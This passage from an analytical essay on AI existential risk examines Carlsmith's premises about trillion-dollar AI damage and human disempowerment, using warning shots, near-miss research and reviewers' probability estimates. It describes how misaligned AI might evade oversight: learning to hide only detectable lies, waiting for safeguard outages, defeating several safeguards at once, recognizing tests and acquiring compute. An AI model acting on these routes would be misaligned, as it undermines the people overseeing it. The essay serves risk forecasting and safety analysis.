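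Where a forecaster draws this line matters more than where they put the trillion-dollar bar, because it changes which worlds count as disempowerment. In the earlier example, 390 of the 650 worlds above the bar did not end in disempowerment. If 40 of those ended in a settlement like this one, counting them would raise the joint probability from 26% to 30% and the overall risk from 5.1% to 5.9%. The chain rule doesn't prevent this increase, because it keeps the total fixed only when the definition of disempowerment stays the same.

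### Counting the same response twice

Carlsmith doubts premises four and five partly because people may respond to AI failures, to warning shots in premise four and to a trillion dollars of damage in premise five. Responses to incidents before total damage passes the trillion-dollar bar can make premise four false, whereas later responses can make only premise five false.

His chapter on correction doesn't divide the responses in this way. He expects that AI systems may cause increasingly severe failures that humans still contain, such as stealing money, seizing infrastructure or manipulating people on a large scale. In response, companies might recall products, governments might pass laws or sign international agreements, and a frightening enough failure might lead to worldwide bans on some automated systems. A reader reassured by this has to decide which premise's probability to lower,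 and by how much. Reviewers had little help with that decision, since the questionnaire Garfinkel filled in has only one summary of the correction chapter, followed by the requests for both probabilities.

The decision can change the total considerably. Imagine another 1,000 worlds in which the first three premises hold, again with invented numbers. In every one, misaligned AI systems do $50 billion of harm before humans contain them. In 250 worlds, governments respond with strict controls that prevent serious trouble afterwards. In the other 750, they do nothing useful. Damage later passes $1 trillion in 600 of those 750 worlds, and 300 of the 600 end in disempowerment. With a trillion-dollar bar, the correct estimates are therefore 60% for premise four and 50% for premise five, which multiply to 30%.

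Now suppose a forecaster understands this world perfectly but counts the controls twice. She starts premise four at 80%, the chance of passing the bar without controls, and correctly lowers it to 60% because there is a 25% chance of getting them. She starts premise five at 50% and cuts that by a quarter too, to 37.5%, because governments might respond with strict controls. Her joint probability is 22.5%. The second cut is a mistake because the worlds with strict controls never reached a trillion dollars of damage, so premise four had already excluded them.

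A different forecaster might leave the controls out of both premises. He reads premise four as a claim about what AI systems will do and premise five as the place for human responses, so he gives premise four 80%. At premise five, he reasons that controls must have failed in any world with a trillion dollars of damage, and he gives it 50%. Each step sounds sensible, but the product, 40%, is too high. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the correct overall risk in this example is 5.9%. Counting the controls twice gives 4.4%, and leaving them out gives 7.9%.

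Changing the bar can also change which premise the controls affect. With a $10 billion bar, every one of these worlds satisfies premise four, because each has had a $50 billion incident. The controls come after that incident, so they now lower the probability of premise five, from 40% to 30%. Someone who changes the bar therefore has to review the reasons behind their probability for each premise as well as the numbers.

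Human responses can reasonably reduce the probability of both premises. If a trillion dollars of damage would provoke a reaction that $50 billion would not, that reaction is a new reason for optimism that applies only to premise five. Carlsmith seems to have this in mind. He mentions globally coordinated responses that would seem "out of the question in less dire circumstances," and when he explains his 40%, he talks about the world getting its act together "at that point." So he probably isn't counting one response twice, though he doesn't estimate how much either response contributes. The estimate for premise five also depends on how people learn from failures, because by then the world has already failed to prevent a trillion dollars of damage. That failure might make a good response less likely, or the shock might make it more likely.

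### Giving warning shots their own estimate

One way to avoid the confusion is to estimate the effect of warning shots separately. Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report, and he collected their responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. One reviewer, the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda, suggested making warning shots an explicit variable.

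To account for warning shots, a forecaster has to estimate the probability that a warning shot occurs and AI systems then do a trillion dollars of damage, and the probability that they do that damage without one, then add the two. A warning shot can't be added to the list as another premise, because all six premises have to be true for the argument to go through, and the damage could happen with or without a warning shot. The example below agrees with Carlsmith's 65% and 40%. The other figures are invented and are shares of the worlds in which his first three premises hold.

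| What happens first | Share of worlds | Pass $1 trillion | End in disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shots, adequate response | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Warning shots, inadequate response | 50% | 45% | 14% |
| No warning shots | 25% | 20% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 65% | 26% |

Multiplying only the chance of a warning shot, the chance of a bad response and the chance of large damage after that gives 45% for premise four instead of 65%, because it leaves out the worlds without warning shots.

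The breakdown is more informative than the 65% alone, because two people could agree on that number for opposite reasons. One might expect no warning shots, and the other might expect plenty but think people will ignore them. The first might want better ways of detecting misaligned behavior, while the second might care more about getting governments ready to act.

It also lets a forecaster update the estimate when a warning shot occurs. In this example, the chance of eventual disempowerment starts at 26%. A warning shot lowers it to 19%, because the most dangerous worlds are the ones with no warning. If people then respond badly, it rises to 28%, and if they respond well, it falls to zero. With different invented numbers, a warning shot could have raised the chance even before anyone responded. A forecaster who has only the 65% and the 40% can't work out whether a warning shot should raise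 or lower the estimate.

This approach requires more estimates, some of them difficult. The forecaster needs the chance of a warning shot, the chance of an adequate response, and separate chances of large damage and of disempowerment for the worlds with and without warning. These depend on each other. Carlsmith argues that more capable systems will be better at predicting which bids for power humans would detect. The same abilities would make a takeover more likely to succeed, so the forecaster would be wrong to apply the same 40% to both groups of worlds. In the table, the chance of disempowerment after a trillion dollars of damage is 31% when people had a warning and 60% when they didn't.

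The forecaster also has to say what counts as a warning shot. In Carlsmith's sense, a lab sees one whenever it shuts down a badly behaved system in testing. If that is enough, warning shots are nearly certain, and the chance of an adequate response to any given one must be low. If only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl counts, warning shots are less likely, but people would probably take them more seriously. The definition is effectively another bar, like the trillion dollars, and a forecaster who moves it has to change both the probability of a warning shot and the probability of an adequate response.

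### A published estimate with a step for warning shots

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog treats warning shots as a separate step in an estimate he published in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, wrote a critical reply to the review and checked his paraphrase of the steps with the blogger.

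The blogger gives a 10% chance that nobody ever builds AI systems that could decide to seize power. If someone does, he gives a 70% chance that ordinary training will keep them from posing an existential threat, and if that fails, a 70% chance that better alignment methods will solve the problem in time. If those fail too, he gives a 60% chance that people will catch the systems doing something frightening, shut them down and ban them worldwide until they can be made safe. If that doesn't happen either, he gives a 20% chance that the systems couldn't defeat humanity. The chance that none of these five things happens is 2.6% (90% × 30% × 30% × 40% × 80%).

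Warning shots matter a great deal to this result, since the total would be 6.5% without the 60% step. The blogger's remaining 40% covers every way in which the step could fail to save people, whether they see nothing alarming, see a warning and don't act, or act and lose. He gives one number for all of these, so his estimate doesn't show which he finds most likely, which is the main thing a separate estimate for warning shots could have shown.

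The blogger's list sets no damage bar, so a corrected incident that cost $50 billion and one that cost $2 trillion would both belong to the same step if they led to a ban. This avoids dividing responses between two premises but still leaves the problem of deciding what a warning shot is. Harms asked the blogger for the smallest incident that would count. The blogger suggested it might be the first time an AI system commits a murder or runs a long-lasting criminal enterprise. Harms replied that some AI systems are already knowingly committing crimes, and he guessed that the blogger wouldn't count a cryptocurrency scam.

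Harms's larger complaint is that the blogger counts some reasons for hope at several steps. The 10% chance that nobody builds dangerous AI already includes the possibility of a global ban, which a warning shot might cause. The step for better alignment methods includes ways of catching a scheming system, such as putting it in a fake situation where it thinks it could do real harm. Harms asks how catching it would help once training has failed to fix the problem. If it helps by frightening people into a ban, then the ban belongs to one of the other steps.

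How much this matters depends on which steps overlap. If half of the 10% came from bans that follow a warning shot, removing them from that step would raise the total only from 2.6% to 2.7%. The overlap with alignment methods could matter more. If the blogger's 70% for that step would fall to 50% without the cases where people are frightened into a ban, the total would be 4.3%. Harms doesn't estimate the size of the overlap, and the blogger might say that his 70% rests mostly on fixing the systems, with detection as part of that process.

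Harms also thinks 60% is far too high for the warning-shot step. For that step to go right, he says, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, band together to stop it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each of these had an 80% chance, all five would happen only about a third of the time, and the blogger's total would rise to 4.4%. To get 60%, each would need a chance of about 90%.

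This is a useful list, but the calculation probably makes the step look less likely than it is. People frightened enough to unite against an AI system and defeat it would presumably be more willing than usual to ban it, so the chance of a ban given everything before it could be well above 80%. Harms accuses the blogger of underestimating risk by multiplying too many middling probabilities, but multiplying the probabilities in his own list could overestimate it in the same way. The ban also might not have to be permanent, since the paraphrase they agreed on only requires it to slow development until people have solved alignment.

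Harms proposes only two steps: whether people ever build superintelligence, which a warning shot might prevent, and whether things turn out fine if they do. One commenter on Carlsmith's collection of reviews similarly merged the last three of the six premises, saying that splitting them up hadn't helped his intuitions. Using fewer steps leaves fewer places to count the same response twice. But a forecaster who merges the steps still has to consider whether people will notice a dangerous system, whether they will act, and whether acting will be enough. After the merge, readers can no longer see how the forecaster judged each question or check whether the estimate took any of them into account.

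## Whether a corrected failure makes later disempowerment less likely

The disempowerment premise applies only after misaligned AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. What happens next depends on whether people can stop the systems responsible and then change enough to prevent something worse. A failure that humans correct could make disempowerment less likely by frightening them into acting. The same failure could also give them good reason to think disempowerment more likely than they had believed, because it shows how dangerous their AI systems are.

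### Nuclear power and climate change

The recalls, laws and bans that might follow an incident are part of what Carlsmith calls corrective feedback loops, because they change the conditions under which companies build the next systems. He notes that people have sometimes held back from technologies that looked too useful to resist. High-profile accidents contributed to large reductions in the use of nuclear power in countries like the US. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more proliferation and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred. People have also avoided cloning humans, mainly for ethical reasons.

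Nuclear power is the closest of these precedents because the response followed accidents, though Carlsmith thinks that response may have done more harm than good. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) contains Nate Soares's critique of the report and Carlsmith's replies. Carlsmith says in those replies that some kinds of incompetence could help with AI, such as a general suspicion of strange new technology or a fierce backlash against small accidents.

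But the retreat from nuclear power was only partial. France went on building reactors after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, while American utilities stopped ordering them. A country that keeps its reactors mainly endangers itself and its neighbors, whereas a single developer that continues with misaligned AI might endanger everyone. So a response to AI failures as strong as the one to nuclear accidents might not be enough.

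Carlsmith doubts that warning shots will suffice, partly because a fix can hide a fault without removing it. If developers penalize a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training may even teach it which lies those are. Soares expects developers to make this kind of mistake in extreme circumstances. He imagines a company that finds its system drawing up plans to kill all humans, retrains it until the plans seem to stop, and goes ahead. Carlsmith replies that people who saw such a plan would react much more strongly, though he is less sure about milder misbehavior.

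Visible failures may also become rarer as systems become more dangerous, because a more strategic system can better predict which bids for power would fail. People might then conclude that their fixes had worked, or that the early failures had come from a lack of intelligence. Carlsmith considers it possible that there will be no period of open misbehavior at all. Much the same understanding may let a system see both the benefits of power and the danger of getting caught.

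People might also understand the problem and carry on anyway. Carlsmith's example is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began paying attention at high levels in the late 1960s, a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s, and the problem is still getting worse. He admits that harm from AI might be more immediate and easier to trace to its cause, which would make it more like a nuclear accident. But AI looks more like fossil fuels in the number of people who have a reason to continue.

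*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalizes this worry with a game-theoretic model of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things humans can), in which a catastrophe would harm all the players. In the model, a warning shot hardly affects the players' decision to deploy first if it only convinces them that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought. It can even speed up the race if a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because a worse catastrophe gives that player more reason to deploy before the rival does.

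In the model, a warning shot works only if it is severe enough to make regulators change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for the harm they cause. This is compatible with corrective feedback loops, some of which consist of such laws, but it suggests that alarm alone would accomplish little. Carlsmith cautions that abstract models of this kind can be a poor guide to actual politics, and notes that drug companies compete intensely without a race to the bottom on safety.

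All the loops need time. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, capabilities might rise so fast that the next failure happens before people have responded to the last one. Fast progress would also give a system or company that is a few months ahead of everyone else a much larger advantage than it would have if progress were slow.

### Soares's narrow band

Everything so far assumes there is a first disaster to learn from. Soares doubts there will be one. To cause it, an AI system would have to be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, and he thinks this range of capability is narrow.

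His argument depends on how the power of a mind grows with the quality of its thinking. He expects he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours by six-year-olds. Similarly, getting 90% of the way to a working design for microscopic machines doesn't give you 90% of the effect. Small improvements in thinking may therefore produce sudden jumps in what a system can do. Developers might spend years getting a system from rat level to monkey level in some domain, and then go straight past the dangerous threshold "in a weekend."

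Carlsmith is sympathetic to the conclusion but questions parts of the argument. The first airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. Similarly, an almost-working version of a dangerous technology might do some damage before a finished version did far more. He finds the six-year-olds example more convincing. He says he has been considering revising his probability for premise five, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment may overlap more than he had assumed.

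How long the band lasts depends on the bar. Suppose the damage a rogue AI system could do grows tenfold every year, from $10 billion this year to $1 trillion in two years and $100 trillion in four, and that systems can disempower humanity in five years. The band then lasts five years with a $10 billion bar, three years with a $1 trillion bar and one year with a $100 trillion bar. Now suppose Soares is right about sudden jumps, and systems can disempower humanity only five weeks after they can do $1 trillion of damage. The band still lasts more than two years with the $10 billion bar, but only five weeks with the $1 trillion bar. With the $100 trillion bar there is no band, because by the time a system could do that much damage, it could also take over.

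Soares remarks in passing that a trillion dollars of damage "is not all that huge a number these days" and offers to use $10 trillion instead. The higher bar leaves even fewer failures that count as high-impact but stop short of disempowerment, which makes his claim about premise five easier to defend. Someone who used a $10 billion bar could accept everything he says about sudden jumps and still expect many high-impact failures that humans correct.

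The effect on the joint probability depends on what the forecaster thinks would happen instead. In the earlier thousand-world example, humans keep control in 390 of the 650 worlds that pass the trillion-dollar bar. Suppose Soares persuades a forecaster that 300 of these 390 worlds are unrealistic. If she decides that AI systems in those worlds would never do a trillion dollars of damage, premise four falls to 35%, premise five rises to 74%, and the joint probability stays at 26%. If she decides that they would go on to take over, premise four stays at 65%, premise five rises to 86%, and the joint probability more than doubles, to 56%. A narrow band between trillion-dollar damage and takeover therefore makes disempowerment more likely only if systems tend to pass through it. Soares thinks they will, because he expects developers to keep making them more capable.

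His argument is also mainly about single systems, but many weak systems could together pass Carlsmith's bar without any of them being close to a takeover. The upper edge of the band depends on human defenses as well as AI capabilities. Better computer security or protection against engineered diseases would raise the capability needed for a takeover, which might widen the band.

### Would society waste the warning?

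Soares's second objection applies even if a warning comes. He describes Covid-19 as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, but bets that the world still won't stop gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. That research has doubtful benefits and only a few academics to defend it, whereas AI would have enormous business interests behind it. People could also dismiss any particular failure by saying the system erred because it was too stupid.

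Carlsmith finds the example of gain-of-function research fairly compelling, but he points out that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked strong reactions despite doing far less harm than Covid-19. He also describes a disaster that he thinks people could not ignore. A rogue AI system crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people, and humans bring it under control only by turning off the whole internet and destroying large numbers of computers. Carlsmith can easily imagine research bans after that, and countries threatening to bomb others that build large computing clusters.

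Soares agrees that this disaster might be enough, but doesn't expect it to happen, because it again requires a system within the narrow band. So the two men disagree more about whether anyone would survive the most terrifying failures than about how people would react to them.

No choice of bar avoids both objections. Lowering it to $10 billion would count many more corrected failures, but a $10 billion incident costs a thousandth of what Soares says the world wasted in the pandemic. Raising it would limit the count to disasters that nobody could ignore, but humans may survive few of these with their power intact. A bar measured in dollars also can't identify the most useful warnings, which would be more frightening than their damage would suggest.

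Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, observed that much of the optimism about AI depends on, or at least accompanies, an expectation of warning shots, and that there are many ways we could fail to get suitable ones. For example, the warning might come too late, people might blame it on a criminal who misused the system, or the company involved might keep it quiet. Kokotajlo was also pessimistic about how well civilization would respond to a suitable warning.

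The warnings that do come may also mislead. In an auction for something of uncertain value, the winner tends to be the bidder who overestimated it most, which economists call the winner's curse. The first AI systems to try to seize power may similarly be the ones that most overestimate their chances. If 1,000 systems each had a 2% chance of success and would try only if they thought they were likely to succeed, the only ones to try would be those that badly misjudged their position. If ten did, there would be about an 82% chance that all ten would fail. Ten failures in ten attempts would make AI takeovers look easy to stop, but we would learn very little from them about a system that could judge its chances correctly.

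One reply to this argument is that developers are trying to prevent such attempts, so the first system to get past them may be the first one capable enough to beat the safeguards, rather than a foolish one. The better developers are at stopping weak systems, the more capable that first system is likely to be. Good safeguards still give people more time, but they may leave them with fewer early failures to learn from.

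### When the response works and the estimate still rises

An incident provides evidence about the risk and also affects what people do next. These two effects can move the risk estimate in opposite directions, and an example with invented numbers illustrates how large each can be.

Suppose alignment (building AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend) is equally likely to be hard or easy. The chance of an event in which misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage is 90% if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy. Suppose also that disempowerment never happens without such an event. If people did nothing afterward, the event would lead to disempowerment 60% of the time when alignment is hard and 10% of the time when it is easy, but their response halves both figures.

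| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| Disempowerment after the event, without a response | 60% | 10% | 51% |
| Disempowerment after the event, with the response | 30% | 5% | 25% |

The risk of disempowerment is 14% before the event (a 55% chance of the event times a 25% risk after it) and 25% once the event has happened. The risk rises even though the response worked exactly as expected, because the event is much more likely when alignment is hard. Seeing it raises the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 82%.

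Whether the response helped depends on how the 25% compares with the 51% that people would have faced without it. Comparing the 25% with the 14% shows how much worse the situation looks now than it did before. A politician would therefore be wrong to conclude that the new laws must have failed just because experts had become more worried, or that the risk must be lower than it used to be just because the laws had halved it.

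The increase doesn't depend on these particular numbers. By the chain rule, passing a bar that every takeover must pass can't lower the estimate. An expected good response can't change this, because the original estimate already included it. Only a better-than-expected response can bring the estimate below its starting value. In the example, the response would have to cut the risk by more than 72%. If the response unexpectedly cut the risk by 90%, the estimate would fall to about 5%.

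The 25% estimate applies when damage has just passed a trillion dollars and nobody knows how the event will end. Learning that humans have contained the event lowers the estimate, by an amount that depends on how much of the remaining risk came from that event. Suppose that, when alignment is hard, a third of the remaining risk comes from the event growing into a takeover and the rest comes from later systems. Containment then lowers the estimate to 19%, still above the original 14%. If two thirds of the risk comes from the event, containment lowers the estimate to 11%. A corrected failure can therefore bring the estimate below the original, but only if most of the remaining risk came from the event.

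The example is probably too optimistic in assuming that the response helps equally whether alignment is easy or hard. If alignment is hard, fixes are more likely to hide faults than remove them. Suppose the response cuts the risk by three quarters when alignment is easy but by only a quarter when it is hard. The risk then rises from 21% before the event to 37% after it, because the event makes it more likely that alignment is hard, which is the case where the response helps least.

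Passing a lower bar would be weaker evidence that alignment is hard, because small disasters would be likely either way. Suppose the chance of at least $10 billion of damage is 98% if alignment is hard and 70% if it is easy. Passing that bar would raise the chance that alignment is hard only to 58%, and the risk of disempowerment from 14% to 17%.

### How people judge near misses

The forecaster in this example interprets the event correctly, but real people may not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, found that people tend to treat near misses as successes, even though only luck prevented a disaster.

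In their first experiment, students, NASA employees and contractors rated a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, including not investigating a possible design flaw. In one version, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of its lucky position relative to the sun. In the third, the spacecraft was in an unlucky position and was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much lower after the failure, although the near miss and the failure differed only in the spacecraft's position.

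In the second set of studies, participants operated a rover on Mars and decided each day whether to drive. At one point there was a 95% chance of a severe dust storm, and driving through a storm carried a 40% chance of catastrophic wheel failure. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data but told only one group that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged. About three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

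Becoming more confident after a safe trip can be reasonable. If the 40% failure rate is exactly right, earlier trips are irrelevant, and driving still has a 38% chance of wrecking the rover. But if a participant thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, three safe trips should lower her estimate from 40% to 24%. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating as an explanation, but concluded that near misses mostly change how risky a situation feels, not the probability people would calculate.

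The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks after near misses they saw as disasters that did not occur, and more precautions after ones they saw as disasters that almost happened. The pattern held in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling.

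This applies more to AI incidents below the bar than to those above it. When a company catches a rogue system before it does any harm, people can easily conclude that the safeguards work, even if an engineer just happened to look at the right log. A trillion dollars of damage would be much harder to mistake for a success, but people might still treat it, or a contained takeover attempt, as proof that humanity can survive such a disaster. The experiments can't show which reaction would prevail, because they tested individuals who faced stated odds and low stakes, while governments and companies would be arguing about what had happened and who was to blame.

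### Scoring an incident by how close it came

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a way to record near misses without treating them as successes. Its Accident Sequence Precursor program, set up in 1979, reviews incidents at American reactors. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the reactor core would have been damaged. If equipment was faulty but no accident had begun, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. An incident counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

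In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The program put the added chance of core damage at about 0.6%, compared with about 20% for a 1975 fire that burned through control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Neither incident damaged a reactor core, so a pass-or-fail test would have given both the same result as a day with no incident.

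A similar score for AI would correct one of the main weaknesses of a damage bar. Suppose four safeguards stand between a misaligned system and a takeover, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. One system gets past three of them and does no harm before the fourth stops it. Another gets past only the first but does $50 billion of damage. The first incident scores 10% and the second scores 0.1%, although the second passes a $10 billion damage bar and the first wouldn't pass any. The scores measure how close each system came to disempowering humanity, which is the subject of premise five.

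Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards becomes much less reliable when the threat can choose when to act. If the last safeguard is down 10% of the time, a random fault has a 10% chance of happening while it is down. But an AI system that knows about these outages can wait for one, and its chance of getting through may be close to 100%. It may also find one method that defeats several safeguards at once, such as stealing the password of someone who controls them all. Multiplying the rates would then make a takeover look far less likely than it is.

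A drop in incidents would also be hard to interpret. Fewer accident precursors at nuclear plants usually suggest that the plants are becoming safer. Fewer incidents with AI systems might mean that the systems are better aligned, or that they are better at waiting for a good opportunity to seek power. Developers can try to tell which by provoking misbehavior in contained environments, as Carlsmith expects them to do, but a sufficiently strategic system might recognize the test and behave well.

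The method should therefore work best for the weak and impulsive systems that are likely to cause the first incidents. For more capable systems, investigators would have to ask what the system knew when it acted, as well as which safeguards held. If a safeguard stopped a system that knew about it and tried to defeat it, that is fairly good evidence that it would stop similar systems. If the system was caught only because it didn't know the safeguard existed, the next one might learn about the safeguard before acting.

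## How reviewers and superforecasters divided the probability

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about what a trillion-dollar AI disaster would lead to. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report, who agreed to publish their comments, also put numbers on this question, as did 21 forecasters with strong track records who later answered nearly the same questionnaire. Several of these respondents gave similar joint probabilities for premises four and five but expected very different outcomes.

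### Twelve reviewers and one questionnaire

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so they are not a random sample of any group. Besides Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Nanda, Soares and Thorstad, they included Leopold Aschenbrenner, the forecaster Eli Lifland, and the philosophers Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace. Aschenbrenner called himself less immersed in the AI debate. Two other reviewers were anonymous: a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2). An economist who works on AI also wrote a review but did not want it published in that format.

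The instructions described the premises as "imprecisely operationalized claims" and asked only for a loose sense of how likely each one was. A footnote illustrated what such a probability means with a bet. If you think Kanye West has less than a 10% chance of being the next president, you would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if he is elected. The questionnaire repeated Carlsmith's wording of premise four without defining "damage".

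Reviewers read Carlsmith's probabilities before giving theirs, which may have influenced them. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for premise four, and the median among the eleven reviewers who gave a probability for that premise is also 65%. That could mean 65% is sensible, or that reviewers started from it and moved only when they had a particular objection. The median for premise five is 50%, somewhat above Carlsmith's 40%.

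The probabilities in the table are conditional on the first three premises being true. The last column gives the chance that misaligned AI does more than $1 trillion of damage but humans keep control.

| Reviewer | High-impact premise | Disempowerment premise | Joint probability | High-impact harm, no disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 52% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35% |
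| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 86% | 5% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 18% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 23% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 30% |
| Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 24% |
| Anonymous 1 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Below 1% | About 80% or more |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% | 39% |

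Soares is missing because he used three steps instead of six. He gave 85% to APS systems becoming feasible by 2070, 95% to alignment being about as hard as premise three says, and 95% to deployed misaligned systems then causing an existential catastrophe, which multiply to about 77%. In the Alignment Newsletter, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah found it hard to turn two of Soares's main objections into concrete disagreements with the report. Soares's third objection is that there is little room between trillion-dollar damage and takeover, so premises four and five are nearly the same event and estimating them separately adds little.

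A reviewer can assign a high joint probability and still estimate a low total risk. Wallace's joint probability of 71% is close to Lifland's 72%, but Wallace puts the total risk at 2% and Lifland puts it at 30%. Wallace gives only a 10% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 and a 30% chance to premise three, while Lifland gives 65% and 75%.

### The same joint probability from different beliefs

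Levinstein and Nanda both arrive at 40%. Levinstein thinks a trillion dollars of damage is more likely than Nanda does, but gives humans a 50% chance of keeping control afterwards, compared with Nanda's roughly one in three.

Levinstein's and Nanda's numbers more likely differ because they disagree about the world than because Levinstein had a lower bar in mind, since both were answering a question that mentioned a trillion dollars. Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and to advantages humans might have that don't depend on intelligence. Both could help people recover from a disaster, which premise five covers. He also raised the possibility that people will hand power to AI systems voluntarily. Nanda thought Carlsmith's account of why people would deploy unsafe systems relied too much on rational cost-benefit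 analysis and too little on human biases.

Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 have similar joint probabilities, 13% and 9%, for different reasons. Aschenbrenner thinks a disaster is likely but would seldom lead to disempowerment, while Anonymous 1 thinks a disaster is unlikely but would nearly always lead to it. Both are optimistic about how people will respond to dangerous AI, but they expect the response at different points. Anonymous 1 expects warning shots and feedback loops to prevent failures before the damage reaches the high-impact bar, which lowers their probability for premise four. Aschenbrenner expects people to stop the systems once they are doing enormous damage, which lowers his probability for premise five.

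Anonymous 1 also rejected the comparison with climate change, arguing that far more actors can emit greenhouse gases than will be able to build APS systems. If only a few organizations can build them, a warning shot has to persuade fewer people. Someone who thinks this way can reasonably be pessimistic about any trillion-dollar disaster that does occur, since it would mean that the defenses they were counting on had already failed, perhaps because the AI systems were unusually capable or the people in charge unusually reckless.

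If the disaster happened, Aschenbrenner's estimate of eventual disempowerment would rise from 13% to 20%, while Anonymous 1's would jump from 9% to 90%. A contained disaster would be evidence about which of them was right, because Aschenbrenner gives it a 52% chance if the first three premises hold, and Anonymous 1 gives it 1%.

Different ideas of where the bar is can't explain most of the disagreement in the table. If reviewers agreed about the risk but pictured different levels of damage, those who gave higher numbers for premise four would give lower ones for premise five. The table mostly shows the opposite. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wallace are high on both, and Thorstad and Garfinkel are fairly low on both. Among the ten reviewers who gave exact numbers, the rank correlation between the two premises is about 0.4, or nearly 0.8 without Anonymous 1. Ten people are too few to establish much,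 and different readings of the bar could still account for some of the variation. But reviewers' views on how hard AI systems will be to contain seem to matter more, since a reviewer who expects containment to be hard has a reason to raise both numbers.

### Aschenbrenner's case for correction

In his August 2021 copy of the *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner gives separate reasons for his two numbers. He accepts 65% for premise four because a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage, even without powerful AI. He says his main arguments are reasons to expect that people would prevent a world takeover by an AI system that had done damage on the scale of climate change, and that they don't necessarily make such damage less likely.

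He mainly argues that misaligned agents already exist and that competition keeps them in check. He regards the Chinese government as a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military. Amazon is powerful and has goals that differ from society's, but governments and markets constrain it. He expects the first dangerous APS systems to appear in a world full of other advanced AI, including specialized systems that defend computer networks against hacking. The American and Chinese militaries would have a strong incentive to ensure their AI systems fought each other instead of collaborating against humans.

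He also thinks people could cut off a rogue system's computing power by physical means, such as using the US Navy to intercept chip shipments or firing missiles at data centers. He expects them to be willing to do this because he thinks societies are far too cautious about new technology. For example, American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus, although this could have brought vaccines forward by months.

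Carlsmith replies that competition protects humans only if humans are still among the competitors. He imagines a world dominated by powerful AI systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. The systems are evenly matched and hold each other in check, but no human institution can compete with any of them.

He doubts that people could easily order one misaligned system to fight another, because they would first need to control the one doing the fighting. They would also be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy so that it could win. Training a system usually takes much more computing power than running it, so a trained system might need only a small share of the world's supply to be dangerous. It could buy or steal that share, or persuade people to provide it.

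Carlsmith allows that better cybersecurity, existing military advantages or control over chips might keep humans competitive for a while even if they don't learn how to align APS systems. He calls this mostly "a temporary fix if it works at all," since the systems would keep improving. This seems to me the weakest point in Aschenbrenner's case, because his examples are mostly about defeating a particular system, while premise five covers everything that happens until 2070. A navy that stops one rogue system helps a great deal if researchers use the extra time to solve alignment, but much less if another company builds a more capable system the following year.

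Aschenbrenner responds by imagining a frightening failure that people manage to shut down, followed by a moratorium on such systems while less dangerous AI helps researchers work on alignment. Carlsmith agrees that early systems could help in this way, but thinks a global moratorium on a profitable and strategically important industry would be hard to achieve.

Aschenbrenner's numbers are harder to compare with other people's because he may have pictured a larger disaster than the question specified. His review describes the damage as "climate-change-scale," and climate change could easily cost far more than a trillion dollars over the century. If he did picture a larger disaster, then at exactly $1 trillion his 65% should be higher and his 20% lower, with the joint probability still at 13%.

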